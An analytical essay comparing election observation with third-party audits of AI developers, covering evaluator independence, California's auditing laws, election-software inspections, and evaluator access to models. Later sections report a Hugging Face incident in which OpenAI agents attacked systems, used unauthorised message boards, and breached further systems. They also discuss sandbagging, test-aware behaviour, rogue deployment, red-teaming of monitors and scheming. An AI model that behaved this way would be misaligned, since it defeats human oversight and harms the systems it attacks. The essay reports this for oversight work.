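Bak-Coleman finds that the same people move among AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another evaluation group, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that funds AI safety. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they will do the most good and has spent heavily on AI risk. As Bak-Coleman describes it, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund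 the charities that set up evaluators. He asks how people would react if a charity linked to investors in BP and Shell paid for those companies' inspectors.

Bak-Coleman expects the replies that some of these donors have moved their stakes in AI companies into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. Neither satisfies him, because he objects to the structure and how it looks to the public, not to anyone's motives. Under METR's written test for conflicts of interest, staff set down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the whole network and doubts that the network passes. METR designed the test for staff working on a particular assessment, so it does not really answer an objection about where the field's money comes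 from.

His evidence shows connections but does not show that they slanted any findings. It is also unclear which way they would bias the findings, since donors with shares in AI companies might prefer reassuring reports, while donors who fear AI catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Few people outside the AI companies and the organisations around them have the skills to do this work. Apollo's public complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot suggests that at least one evaluator will criticise its host.

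Researchers can judge election observers by their record as well as their connections. Kelley classed a group as less critical if it criticised "highly problematic" elections less than half the time. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for AI evaluators, because they have published too few verdicts and there is no independent list of the models that deserved criticism. For now, outsiders have to judge evaluators by their funders, their staff and the terms they accept, which are weaker evidence than a record.

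### Licensing, and the objection to it

Many proposals would have the state decide who is qualified to evaluate AI developers. Under the most popular version, a government sets safety goals and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the non-profit Fathom turned a related version into model legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs.

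AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay also published by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would typically select and pay their certifiers under these schemes. A strict IVO would lose customers to a lenient one. Licensing can exclude the equivalent of a zombie monitor, but developers could still choose the least demanding licensed firm, much as an election host can find lenient missions among the Declaration's endorsers.

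California's new law is open to this objection, though it has some protections. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to draw up criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. The IVO must be independent of the company in its operations and management, and must report each year any funding changes relevant to its independence.

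The law does not require developers to hire an IVO and offers them little reward for doing so. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have given certified developers a presumption in court that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. This weakens the case for hiring an IVO, but it also makes a lenient certificate less valuable, so developers have less reason to shop for one.

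A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier draft would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit. Voluntary research like Apollo's pilot probably falls outside the law, because its purpose is not to check compliance.

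Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills and the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, opposed them. In its comments on SB 813, the BSA complained that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for an IVO. The criticism is fair because nobody can tell how much a California designation will be worth until the agency writes its criteria.

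### Taking the choice away from the developer

The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance as a remedy. Unlike a certifier, an insurer that is lenient with a dangerous developer has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to be strict. This should work best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough for the insurer to cover. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because insurers have little past experience to estimate the odds from. An insurer also can't lose more than its capital, so once losses exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra.

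Pooled funding would keep the evaluators but end direct payments from developers, who would instead pay into a common fund that someone else distributes. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 calls for pooled funding and for safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. ODIHR pays for its missions in a similar way, but the OSCE's budget needs the consent of every participating state, and the states have repeatedly failed to agree on one. Contributions to an AI fund would need to be compulsory, or a developer could punish the evaluators by withholding its share. Even with pooled funding, if developers still chose their evaluators, an evaluator that wanted to be invited back would have a reason to be lenient.

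Independence also requires that someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. No authority can assign election observers to a sovereign state such as Azerbaijan, but a government could assign evaluators to a company such as OpenAI. A public body could license evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers and decide which developer each one evaluates.

Good evidence for this comes from pollution auditing. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit whatever the true level. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in which some plants instead got an auditor chosen at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants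 went on to pollute less. The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it does not show how much each contributed. It is also much easier to spot-check a chimney's emissions than a judgement about whether a model would deceive its developers.

Assignment would be harder with AI evaluators because there are few of them. A random draw among a dozen organisations would often send a biosecurity group to study deception, so the public body would have to match skills to tasks. That would give it discretion, and others a reason to lobby it. It would also need to hear objections from developers, who could reasonably refuse an evaluator that works for a competitor. Under the Declaration's test for accreditation, a developer could reject an evaluator based on clear, reasonable rules that apply to everyone, but not because it disliked the evaluator's last report.

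Even Fathom, which backed SB 813, accepts part of the case against a free market in evaluators. It argues that participation should be mandatory where risks are catastrophic, and that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones. It also ranks OpenAI's policy proposal weakest on independence because developers would hire their own auditors.

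## What election observers may see, and why it seldom includes the counting software

Accreditation lets an observer into a polling station or an election commission. Paragraph 12(b) of the Declaration of Principles covers what she may examine there, and calls for the host to guarantee unimpeded access "to all stages of the election process and all election technologies", in the wording given by the ACE Project. Read literally, this includes the software, hardware and databases that record, transmit and add up votes. But observer organisations assume in their own guides to voting technology that missions will hardly ever examine these systems.

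### What paragraph 12(b) asks for

The guarantee extends to certification, in which an official body or laboratory checks a voting system against set standards, usually well before the vote. Observers who saw only the certificate would not know how thorough the certifier had been or whether it was independent of the manufacturer. The OSCE's *Handbook for the Observation of New Voting Technologies* (2013), which sets out ODIHR's methods, suggests asking about both. It also suggests asking how much the certifier was paid, because a very small fee may indicate that it approved the system with little scrutiny.

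Under the Declaration, hosts may not require observers to sign confidentiality or non-disclosure agreements in return for access. A mission exists to report in public, so an observer who learned of a serious fault under such an agreement could do little with the knowledge. ODIHR goes further and tells its observers not to sign these agreements at all. If a host or manufacturer insists on one, the mission has to do without the documents.

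The ban on certifying technology applies only to observers. Approving a voting system is the national authorities' job, and a mission that took it on would share responsibility for an election it is supposed to judge. According to the OSCE handbook, observers who see source code (the human-readable text of a program) should make clear to the authorities that reading it does not amount to certifying the system.

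The next clause covers access to people, including election officials, legislators, security officials, parties and journalists. It does not name the companies that make voting machines, though they presumably count among "all persons concerned with election processes". The host should also guarantee that nobody will suffer reprisals for giving a mission information, which would protect an engineer who reported a fault.

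Paragraph 9 of the Declaration limits observers' access by requiring missions to respect the host country's laws. If the law keeps the software secret, observers can criticise the law but cannot insist on seeing the software. Under paragraph 12, the mission should then not go ahead, but in practice it usually does.

### At the polling station, the tally centre and the election commission

Most observers on election day have no technical training, and ODIHR does not expect it. Where people vote on machines, observers watch officials set up the machines and note whether the officials show that the memory contains no votes. They check that the seals over the data ports are in place and, if they have a list, that the serial numbers match it. During the day they look for screens so bright that other people can read a voter's choice, for long queues, and for the manufacturer's technicians opening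 a machine with no election official present. At closing, they check whether officials follow the procedures for ending the vote and starting the count.

All of this is useful, but it concerns only how people handle the machine. An unbroken seal is some evidence that nobody has used the port since an official sealed it, but observers cannot learn anything from it about the program that was already inside.

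Tally centres are harder to observe. Observers can follow paper ballots as clerks count them, but in a computerised centre they see technicians sitting at screens. The Carter Center's *Developing a Methodology for Observing Electronic Voting* (2007) acknowledges that it is very difficult to tell what the technicians are doing. The European Union's *Practical Core Team Guidelines for Observing the Use of ICTs in Elections* (2025) lists indirect signs for observers to check, such as whether results arrive at a steady pace, how staff double-check the figures they type in, and whether party agents are present and understand the procedure. Entering the results can take days, so a mission may need separate teams to observe it. Even this limited access depends on the host's goodwill, and in Armenia some officials kept observers away from data entry.

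The best check at this stage is to compare each polling station's paper result with the figures that the central computer publishes. Anyone can do this if the stations print or write out their results and give copies to observers and parties. ODIHR treats these result sheets as a key safeguard even where voting is electronic. Observers can also use the sheets to estimate the whole result independently, without looking at the software.

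A specialist in the core team, whom ODIHR calls the new voting technologies analyst, studies the electronic system itself. The analyst mostly reads documents and interviews people to find out why the country bought the system, who sold it, who tested it and what the results were. The Carter Center's draft method used a questionnaire with 144 questions in eight areas, including the law, the purchase of the equipment, security and what happens when a machine fails. In ODIHR's view, if officials have no document on how they deal with a known technical problem, its absence may be more informative than the documents they do have.

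Observers can watch some steps directly. In many internet voting systems, election officials create a secret key that unlocks the electronic ballot box, split it among several smart cards and bring the cardholders back together after voting ends. In a sealing ceremony, officials record the exact version and settings of the software once testing is over, so that any later change will be detectable. The European Union guidelines call this ceremony the only moment when parties and others can verify that the system about to be used is the one the auditors examined.

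The organisations disagree slightly about how much testing an analyst may do. ODIHR's observers must not take part in any. *Observing Electronic Voting* (Stonestreet and Davis-Roberts, 2010), a discussion paper for the Carter Center, would let missions try out devices and software outside the voting period to understand how they work, but not reverse-engineer or hack them. Under either rule, a mission cannot attack the system to see whether it breaks, which is how security researchers find many of the worst faults.

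Missions therefore mostly assess how others have checked the software. They ask whether a competent and independent body examined it, whether parties and local groups could examine it too, and what happened to the problems they found. Missions can expose a sham audit this way, but they can't find a fault that a genuine audit missed.

### What keeps missions away from the code

Participants at a Carter Center workshop in November 2006 agreed that there was a general shortage of experts able to observe electronic voting, in rich countries as well as poor ones. A single analyst may have to cover computer security, election law and procurement. Stonestreet and Davis-Roberts recommend sending several analysts, partly because a finding that experts agree on is more convincing than one person's opinion.

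The analysts also arrive late. A full ODIHR mission normally reaches the country six to eight weeks before the vote, long after officials have chosen, bought and certified the system. ODIHR can send experts earlier if its needs assessment mission recommends it, but an early visit depends on an early invitation. The Carter Center did not get one when it tried out its new method in Venezuela.

Venezuela suited the trial because 99.5 per cent of its polling places used electronic voting, on touch-screen machines from a company called Smartmatic. The opposition feared that the central computer could send altered totals back to the machines during the day. The electoral council agreed to keep the machines disconnected until the polls closed, and scheduled a series of audits around the presidential election of 3 December 2006. The audits began in October, but the council sent its invitations so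 late that the Center's team arrived only in mid-November. Many of the hardware and software checks had finished by then, and the team had to ask others how they had gone. The team was in time for the election-night audit, in which officials counted the paper receipts from 54 per cent of the machines, so it saw mainly the paper records even though the council was willing to open much of its system to observers.

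Specialists need weeks or months to read the source code of a large system properly. According to ODIHR's 2013 handbook, missions are unlikely to have "the time or capacity" to do so. Stonestreet and Davis-Roberts reached the same view in 2010 and added that missions would probably lack access to the code as well. Under the European Union's guidelines, updated in March 2025, its analyst is not supposed to conduct audits.

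Even if observers had time to read the code and found nothing wrong, their review would be worth little unless they also knew that the voting machines ran that code. Before an election, a program called a compiler turns the code into instructions that a machine can run, and officials copy those instructions onto thousands of machines. Someone could give the compiler different code or change the instructions afterwards. Officials can offer a digital fingerprint, which is a short string calculated from a file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. But if the voting machine calculates its own fingerprint, a tampered machine can display the right one. ODIHR warns that publishing the code may be "of limited value" unless people can check that it is the code in use. AI evaluators have a similar problem if a developer shows them one version of a model and releases another.

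Observers also have more to cover than before. Nearly every OSCE country now relies on some form of information technology to run its elections, as ODIHR notes in its *Handbook for the Observation of Information and Communication Technologies (ICT) in Elections*. The OSCE's *New technologies used in elections must be in line with democratic standards* (2024) reported that this newer edition, which ODIHR presented in Warsaw that year, adds electronic registration, the verification of voters and candidates, and cybersecurity to the subjects that observers should cover.

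Some would say that expert inspection is the wrong goal. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without any specialist knowledge". On that view, having to trust an observer's reading of the code is little better for voters than having to trust the election commission's. The argument is strong for elections, where paper ballots offer a simple alternative.

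### Kenya, 2017

The outcome of Kenya's presidential election of 8 August 2017 depended on the part of the process that observers had seen least. At each of 40,883 polling stations, an official wrote the result on a paper form, Form 34A. The official then typed the figures into an electronic kit, photographed the form and was supposed to send both at once to the constituency and national tallying centres. Constituency officials added up the results on a second form, Form 34B. The law required electronic transmission so that any change to the figures on their way to Nairobi would leave a mismatch.

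Within two days, several international missions had praised the voting and the counting at polling stations. John Kerry, the former US secretary of state, who co-led the Carter Center's mission with the former Senegalese prime minister Aminata Touré, praised the electoral commission's work and urged the losers to take any complaints to court. The European Union's chief observer said that her team had seen no sign of manipulation in the voting. The missions also said that the tallying was not over, but their praise got far more attention.

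On 11 August the commission declared that the incumbent, Uhuru Kenyatta, had beaten Raila Odinga by 54 per cent to 44 (Mutuma, *Kenya's annulled presidential election*, 2021), a lead of about 1.5 million votes (Africanews, *Kenya's EC criticised by Supreme Court for refusing to comply with orders*, 2017). Odinga said hackers had got into the commission's servers and altered the count, and he petitioned the Supreme Court.

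The Supreme Court of Kenya's *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017) records the commission's damaging admission that it had declared a winner without results from 11,883 polling stations. Four days later, it still lacked authentic Forms 34A from 5,015 stations, representing up to 3.5 million votes, more than twice Kenyatta's lead. It had relied on the constituency totals. The commission blamed poor mobile coverage at some 11,000 stations, but the judges replied that officials could have travelled to a place with a signal within a few hours.

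Odinga's lawyers asked for access to the system, and the court granted 19 of their 26 requests, according to The Elephant's *2017 the end of the Kenyan judiciary's independence* (2019). The commission objected that access would endanger the security of its data. On 28 August the judges overruled the objection but partly addressed it by letting Odinga's side read and copy the records without changing anything. Two university lecturers in computing would advise the court on whether the commission complied.

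The next day Odinga's side complained that the commission was not obeying, as JURIST's *Kenya electoral commission fails to offer opposition server access* (2017) reported. The lecturers' account largely bore this out. The commission did hand over some material, but much of it was not what the court had ordered:

| What the court ordered | What the commission provided |
|---|---|
| Records of who had logged in to the servers | Log files on a hard disk, whose source it refused to disclose |
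| Certified results of attempts to break into the system | Uncertified documents |
| The location of each electronic kit around election day | The locations of the polling stations |
| Agreements with technical partners, and a list of the data links they used | The agreements without the list |
| Scanned result forms, with the option to copy them | Permission to read them, two hours before the hearings closed |

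The commission also refused to reveal how it had set up its internal firewall, again citing security. The court's experts disagreed that disclosure would weaken the system, and said that without the information it was hard to tell whether anyone had hacked it. On the afternoon of 29 August the commission offered what it called live access, but nobody could view the logs.

Kenya's constitution gives the Supreme Court only 14 days to decide a presidential petition, so delaying the evidence by a few days could have been as effective as refusing to produce it. The judges removed that advantage by drawing an adverse inference, which means they held the missing evidence against the commission. They reasoned that the login records could have proved or disproved the hacking claim, and that a commission with nothing to hide would have produced them unasked. The Supreme Court of Kenya's *Determination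 Of Petition Without Reasons* (2017), a majority decision issued on 1 September, annulled the result and ordered a new election within 60 days. The court gave its full reasons on 20 September. Associated Press (2017) reported that the refusal to open the computer system was the main ground for the annulment.

The court never established that anyone had hacked the count. Its adverse inference left open whether intruders had altered the data, the commission's own officials had interfered with it, or the commission had bungled the transmission and would not admit it. Kenyatta may well have won the most votes in August. Odinga boycotted the repeat election on 26 October, and Kenyatta won it easily.

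The missions may have been right about the polling stations they had visited, but they spoke too confidently while results were still being transmitted, a process few of them could follow. The Carter Center (2017) later set out changes needed to put the ruling into practice before the new vote. But only a court could order the commission to produce its logs and impose consequences if it refused.

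### Estonia, Switzerland and Brazil

Outsiders have sometimes examined election software in depth. Estonia lets people vote over the internet in national and local elections. In October 2013 it accredited several foreign computer security researchers as observers of its municipal elections, including J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Harri Hursti, a Finnish specialist in voting machines. They watched officials run the system and studied the official videos of the procedures. Estonia had published the server software that year, so the team could also build a copy of the system in a laboratory and attack it.

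*Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2014) described careless habits, such as officials typing passwords in view of a camera and moving results on a personal memory stick. In the laboratory, the researchers showed that malicious software could change a vote on a voter's computer or change the result on the counting server. They found no evidence that anyone had done either in a real election. Estonia's authorities rejected the conclusion that the country should stop using the system, arguing that their safeguards would prevent or detect such attacks. Accreditation let the researchers see how staff behaved, and the published code let them carry out attacks that no observer could ethically attempt on a live election.

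ODIHR has been commenting on Estonia's internet voting system for about 20 years. In *Recommendations to OSCE/ODIHR (on How to Give Better Recommendations for Internet Voting)*, Willemson objects that Estonia cannot carry out some of ODIHR's recommendations, and that others would weaken one part of the system to strengthen another without ODIHR saying which it prefers. Willemson works for Cybernetica, which has helped to build the system, so he is hardly neutral. Still, the problems he describes are what one would expect when generalists assess a system they cannot test.

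Swiss rules for the newest kind of internet voting system required its operator, Swiss Post, to publish the source code, which it did in February 2019. People who wanted the official copy had to register and accept conditions on how they reported flaws. Many researchers disliked the conditions, and copies soon circulated that didn't require accepting them. In March, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague announced that they had found a serious flaw.

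The flaw was in a step called mixing. Servers shuffled and re-encrypted the votes so that nobody could link a vote to a voter, and each server then had to produce a mathematical proof that it had not swapped any votes. The proof was sound only if nobody knew how certain numbers it relied on were related, and the software did nothing to ensure this. Someone who controlled a server and chose the numbers could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Swiss Post replied that an attacker would need control of its secure computers and help from insiders. It also said that its Spanish supplier, Scytl, had known of the error since 2017 and had not fully corrected it. After further faults were discovered, Swiss Post withdrew the system from the votes due that May.

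A private expert review of the Swiss system before publication had not been enough. The three researchers needed the code, rare expertise in cryptography and the freedom to announce what they found, but not accreditation or a visit to Switzerland.

Brazil allows inspection on tighter terms. Its electoral court, which runs the elections and controls the voting machines' software, lets parties, universities, the police and other approved bodies read the code on its premises before each election. Since 2009 it has also held public tests in which selected teams try to break the machines. In the 2012 test, a team led by the computer scientist Diego Aranha noticed that the machines shuffled stored votes using a number based on their start-up time. The machines printed that time on a public document, so the team could undo the shuffle and recover the order in which people had voted. Anyone who had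 noted the order of the queue could then work out who had voted for whom. In 2017 another team led by Aranha found secret keys in the code and used them to run altered software on a machine. The court fixed faults after the tests, so even short, supervised access made the system safer.

Restricted access can also leave doubts that the inspectors may not want to settle. Brazil's armed forces took part in the inspections before the 2022 presidential election, which the incumbent, Jair Bolsonaro, lost after years of attacking the voting machines. Their report that November presented no evidence of fraud, but the defence ministry then stressed that it did not rule fraud out, because its technicians had been limited in what they could examine. The complaint about access had some merit, and it also served Bolsonaro's interests well.

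International observation missions rarely inspect the counting software. The evidence comes mainly from their own guides, which show what missions plan to do rather than what every mission has done, but it is consistent across ODIHR, the European Union and the Carter Center. Other outsiders have done so: researchers have examined the software of several countries and found serious faults. They could usually do this because a government published the code or let them in, and because they could concentrate on the software and leave the rest of the election to others.

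### Voting-machine companies and their secrets

Many governments buy their voting systems from private companies, so election observers already deal, though indirectly, with firms that have trade secrets and competitors. The European Union's missions normally address recommendations about technology to the election commission, not the supplier. The missions' guidelines warn analysts that a supplier with a proprietary system may claim confidentiality to avoid giving information. Law or contract may also bar auditors hired by the commission from talking to the mission.

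Observer organisations do not accept that a contract can settle whether voting software stays secret. ODIHR's 2013 handbook says a voting system should not become secret "by a private agreement between a vendor and the state authorities". Similarly, the Declaration of Principles community's *General principles and guidelines related to ICT and elections* (2022) states that trade secrecy and intellectual property "should not be used as justifications to thwart the principle of transparency". It also asks suppliers to take as much care as they would with critical infrastructure, but it is technical guidance that binds neither suppliers nor governments. The European Union's 2025 guidelines are also softer than paragraph 12(b), since they say that disclosure should be compatible with legitimate concerns about intellectual property and security. Observers and suppliers could both cite either text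 to support their position.

Companies can influence the official checks as well. In 2007 the Carter Center noted that voting-machine manufacturers in the United States often paid the laboratories that tested their products, and that this could undermine the certification. Critics see the same conflict of interest in letting AI developers hire their own auditors. Some election commissions also know too little about the system to manage without the supplier, so even their own account of the software comes from the supplier.

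Outside researchers can get access to counting software when someone with power over the company demands it, as a court did in New Jersey. In 2008 Sequoia Voting Systems threatened legal action when the state's election officials planned to let Princeton researchers study its machines, and the officials dropped the plan. A judge hearing a lawsuit about the same machines then ordered that a team led by one of the researchers, Andrew Appel, be given both the machines and the source code. The team found that a person with a few minutes alone with a machine could replace a chip and make it miscount votes. The judge delayed the report's release for a few weeks, then let the researchers publish it in October.

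In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, ordered a review of the voting systems used in the state. She did not need a lawsuit to get access, because manufacturers needed her approval to sell there. Three of them, Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, supplied machines and source code to teams led by the University of California. The teams had about two months and found serious weaknesses in all three systems. They published their main findings and put the details that would help an attacker in confidential annexes. Bowen then withdrew her approval of the systems and restored it only on the condition that counties and manufacturers tighten security.

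## What evaluators may see inside an AI developer

Some evaluators have had far more access to AI developers than election observers usually have to a host country's vote-counting software. Developers have shown them unreleased models, internal documents and records of a serious incident, and have let them question staff. But each developer decides what to show and for how long. As Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have.

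### From the released model to the people who built it

An evaluator can learn different things from each part of a developer's work. The table starts with what customers can see and moves inwards.

| What an evaluator may examine | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The released model | What the public can get the model to do |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do if someone got past its refusals and filters |
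| The model's written reasoning | How it reached an answer, and whether it was really trying |
| Its weights and internal computations | Whether it has abilities or tendencies that rarely show in its answers |
| Training records | How its behaviour arose, and how the developer reacted to warning signs |
| Internal deployments | What the company's own AI agents can reach, and who monitors them |
| Incident logs | What has already gone wrong |
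| Staff | What the records mean and what is missing from them |

Anyone can test a released model, but its safeguards make its capabilities hard to measure. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate programs, called classifiers, to block harmful questions and answers. An evaluator who gets a refusal doesn't learn whether the model could have helped. For testing, a developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse, and switch the classifiers off. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on how much customers can use a model may leave an evaluator with too few answers for reliable statistics. Tests of a released model also come too late to affect the decision to release it.

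Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model fails at a task, this text may show whether it lacked the ability, declined to help or did badly on purpose (sandbagging). *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading such text. It also warns that competition may push developers towards models that don't reason in readable language.

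A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it behaves. Its activations are the numbers it calculates from those weights for a particular input. Researchers can also record log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next piece of text. As a hypothetical example, if a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 100 answers has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Apollo Research (2026) also wants access to models' internals because a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well during it.

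Tests of a company's products may miss the models it uses only internally. For example, about 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for production, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An evaluator who examined only models due for release would not have tested that model.

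### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and her or his colleagues' paper sorts evaluators' access into three levels.

At AL1, the evaluator can question the model but gets minimal information about how the developer built and tested it. AL2 adds limited access to the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, and substantial information on topics such as training data, safeguards and the developer's own test results. At AL3, the evaluator can examine all the internals, train the model further to see what it can be made to do, and get comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large gains in ability, and AL3 for models that are a step change or whose release decision depends on the evaluation.

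What evaluators can learn also depends on how long they have access. They may get no access before release, a few days, or more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With longer access, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and repeat any that go wrong.

The levels are meant to specify the "appropriate" access that signatories to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise evaluators. Under the Code, appropriate can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On that reading, a developer could keep its promise by giving evaluators only the model's answers and minimal information.

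*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits by how far outsiders can rely on their conclusions. Its 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research. An audit at AAL-1, the lowest of the paper's four AI Assurance Levels, examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. The paper considered this the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026. At AAL-2, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would monitor the company continuously and be able to rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

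A high access level doesn't guarantee a high assurance level. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model could still depend on the company's word that it was using that model and running nothing more dangerous elsewhere. The resulting audit would probably rank near AAL-1. To find out whether managers ignored a warning, an auditor needs internal records and interviews more than model activations.

### What METR received in 2026

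For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It studied their internal models and how the companies used them, and it received information on how fast AI was progressing. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures.

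Any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. METR acknowledged that it offered this option partly because its work depends on good relations with companies. METR looked at each company as a whole, as Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2, but relied on what the companies chose to tell it.

METR has also tested developers' defences directly. In March it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The evaluators had much more freedom in this respect than ODIHR's observers, who are not allowed to take part in any testing of a voting system.

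METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was shorter and had narrower terms. On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

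The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It received about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. On the first two visits it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR described the gaps in this set, OpenAI supplied a much larger one, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

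METR then checked whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Election observers similarly compare polling stations' result sheets with the published totals. The check is weaker here because both sets of records came from OpenAI, but a company trying to hide an agent would have had to remove it consistently from both.

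OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' breaches of more OpenAI systems after 13 July. METR could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. METR could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

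The team had six days, and the transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, spending about $400,000 of free credit from the company. Copies of that model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. With more time, people could have read more of the records themselves.

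In October, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It has kept the right to remove some sensitive information from what the evaluators publish. It has promised permanent access on the same terms as its own risk-assessment teams, so METR presumably would not see anything the company withholds from those teams.

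Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show the change in access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms, with only the company's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published 16 days later, Anthropic also supplied extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a judgement an evaluator could hardly have made from the report alone.

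### How far the comparison with counting machinery goes

AI evaluators, like inspectors of vote-counting software, need to know that the version they examined is the version in use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to include the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions change.

Evaluators can learn less from reading a model's weights than from reading a voting machine's source code. People write source code, so an expert with enough time can find the line that miscounts votes. Training produces a model's weights, and an evaluator who reads through them will mostly see numbers. Researchers can study activations for signs of what a model is doing, but they still need experiments to find out how it behaves. Publishing the code of the Swiss voting system let outsiders find a specific error in a proof, whereas publishing a model's weights lets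 them run more and better tests, which are valuable but much less conclusive.

Election experts also know what the software should do, because any set of valid ballots has one correct total. Developers and evaluators have no comparable definition of safe behaviour for every request a model might receive. Evaluators with deep access to a model can therefore conclude less than election experts could with deep access to a voting machine.

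Evaluators who test a finished model may resemble ODIHR's technology analysts most closely in their timing, since both arrive after others have made most of the important decisions.

### Looking at training as well as the finished model

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for bringing evaluators in earlier. Apollo is concerned about scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection at the end of training only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and researchers cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations.

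Such a model might have been easier to catch earlier. Its reasoning might have been readable halfway through training, for example, or it might have misbehaved clumsily before it learned to be careful. Apollo proposes three kinds of review that could find this:

- Evaluators could test checkpoints from different stages of training. They could send the developer a fixed set of tests to run or, better, question the checkpoints themselves and follow up on surprising answers.
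- They could inspect the training data, the tasks and the rewards, to see whether training had repeatedly rewarded the model for deception.
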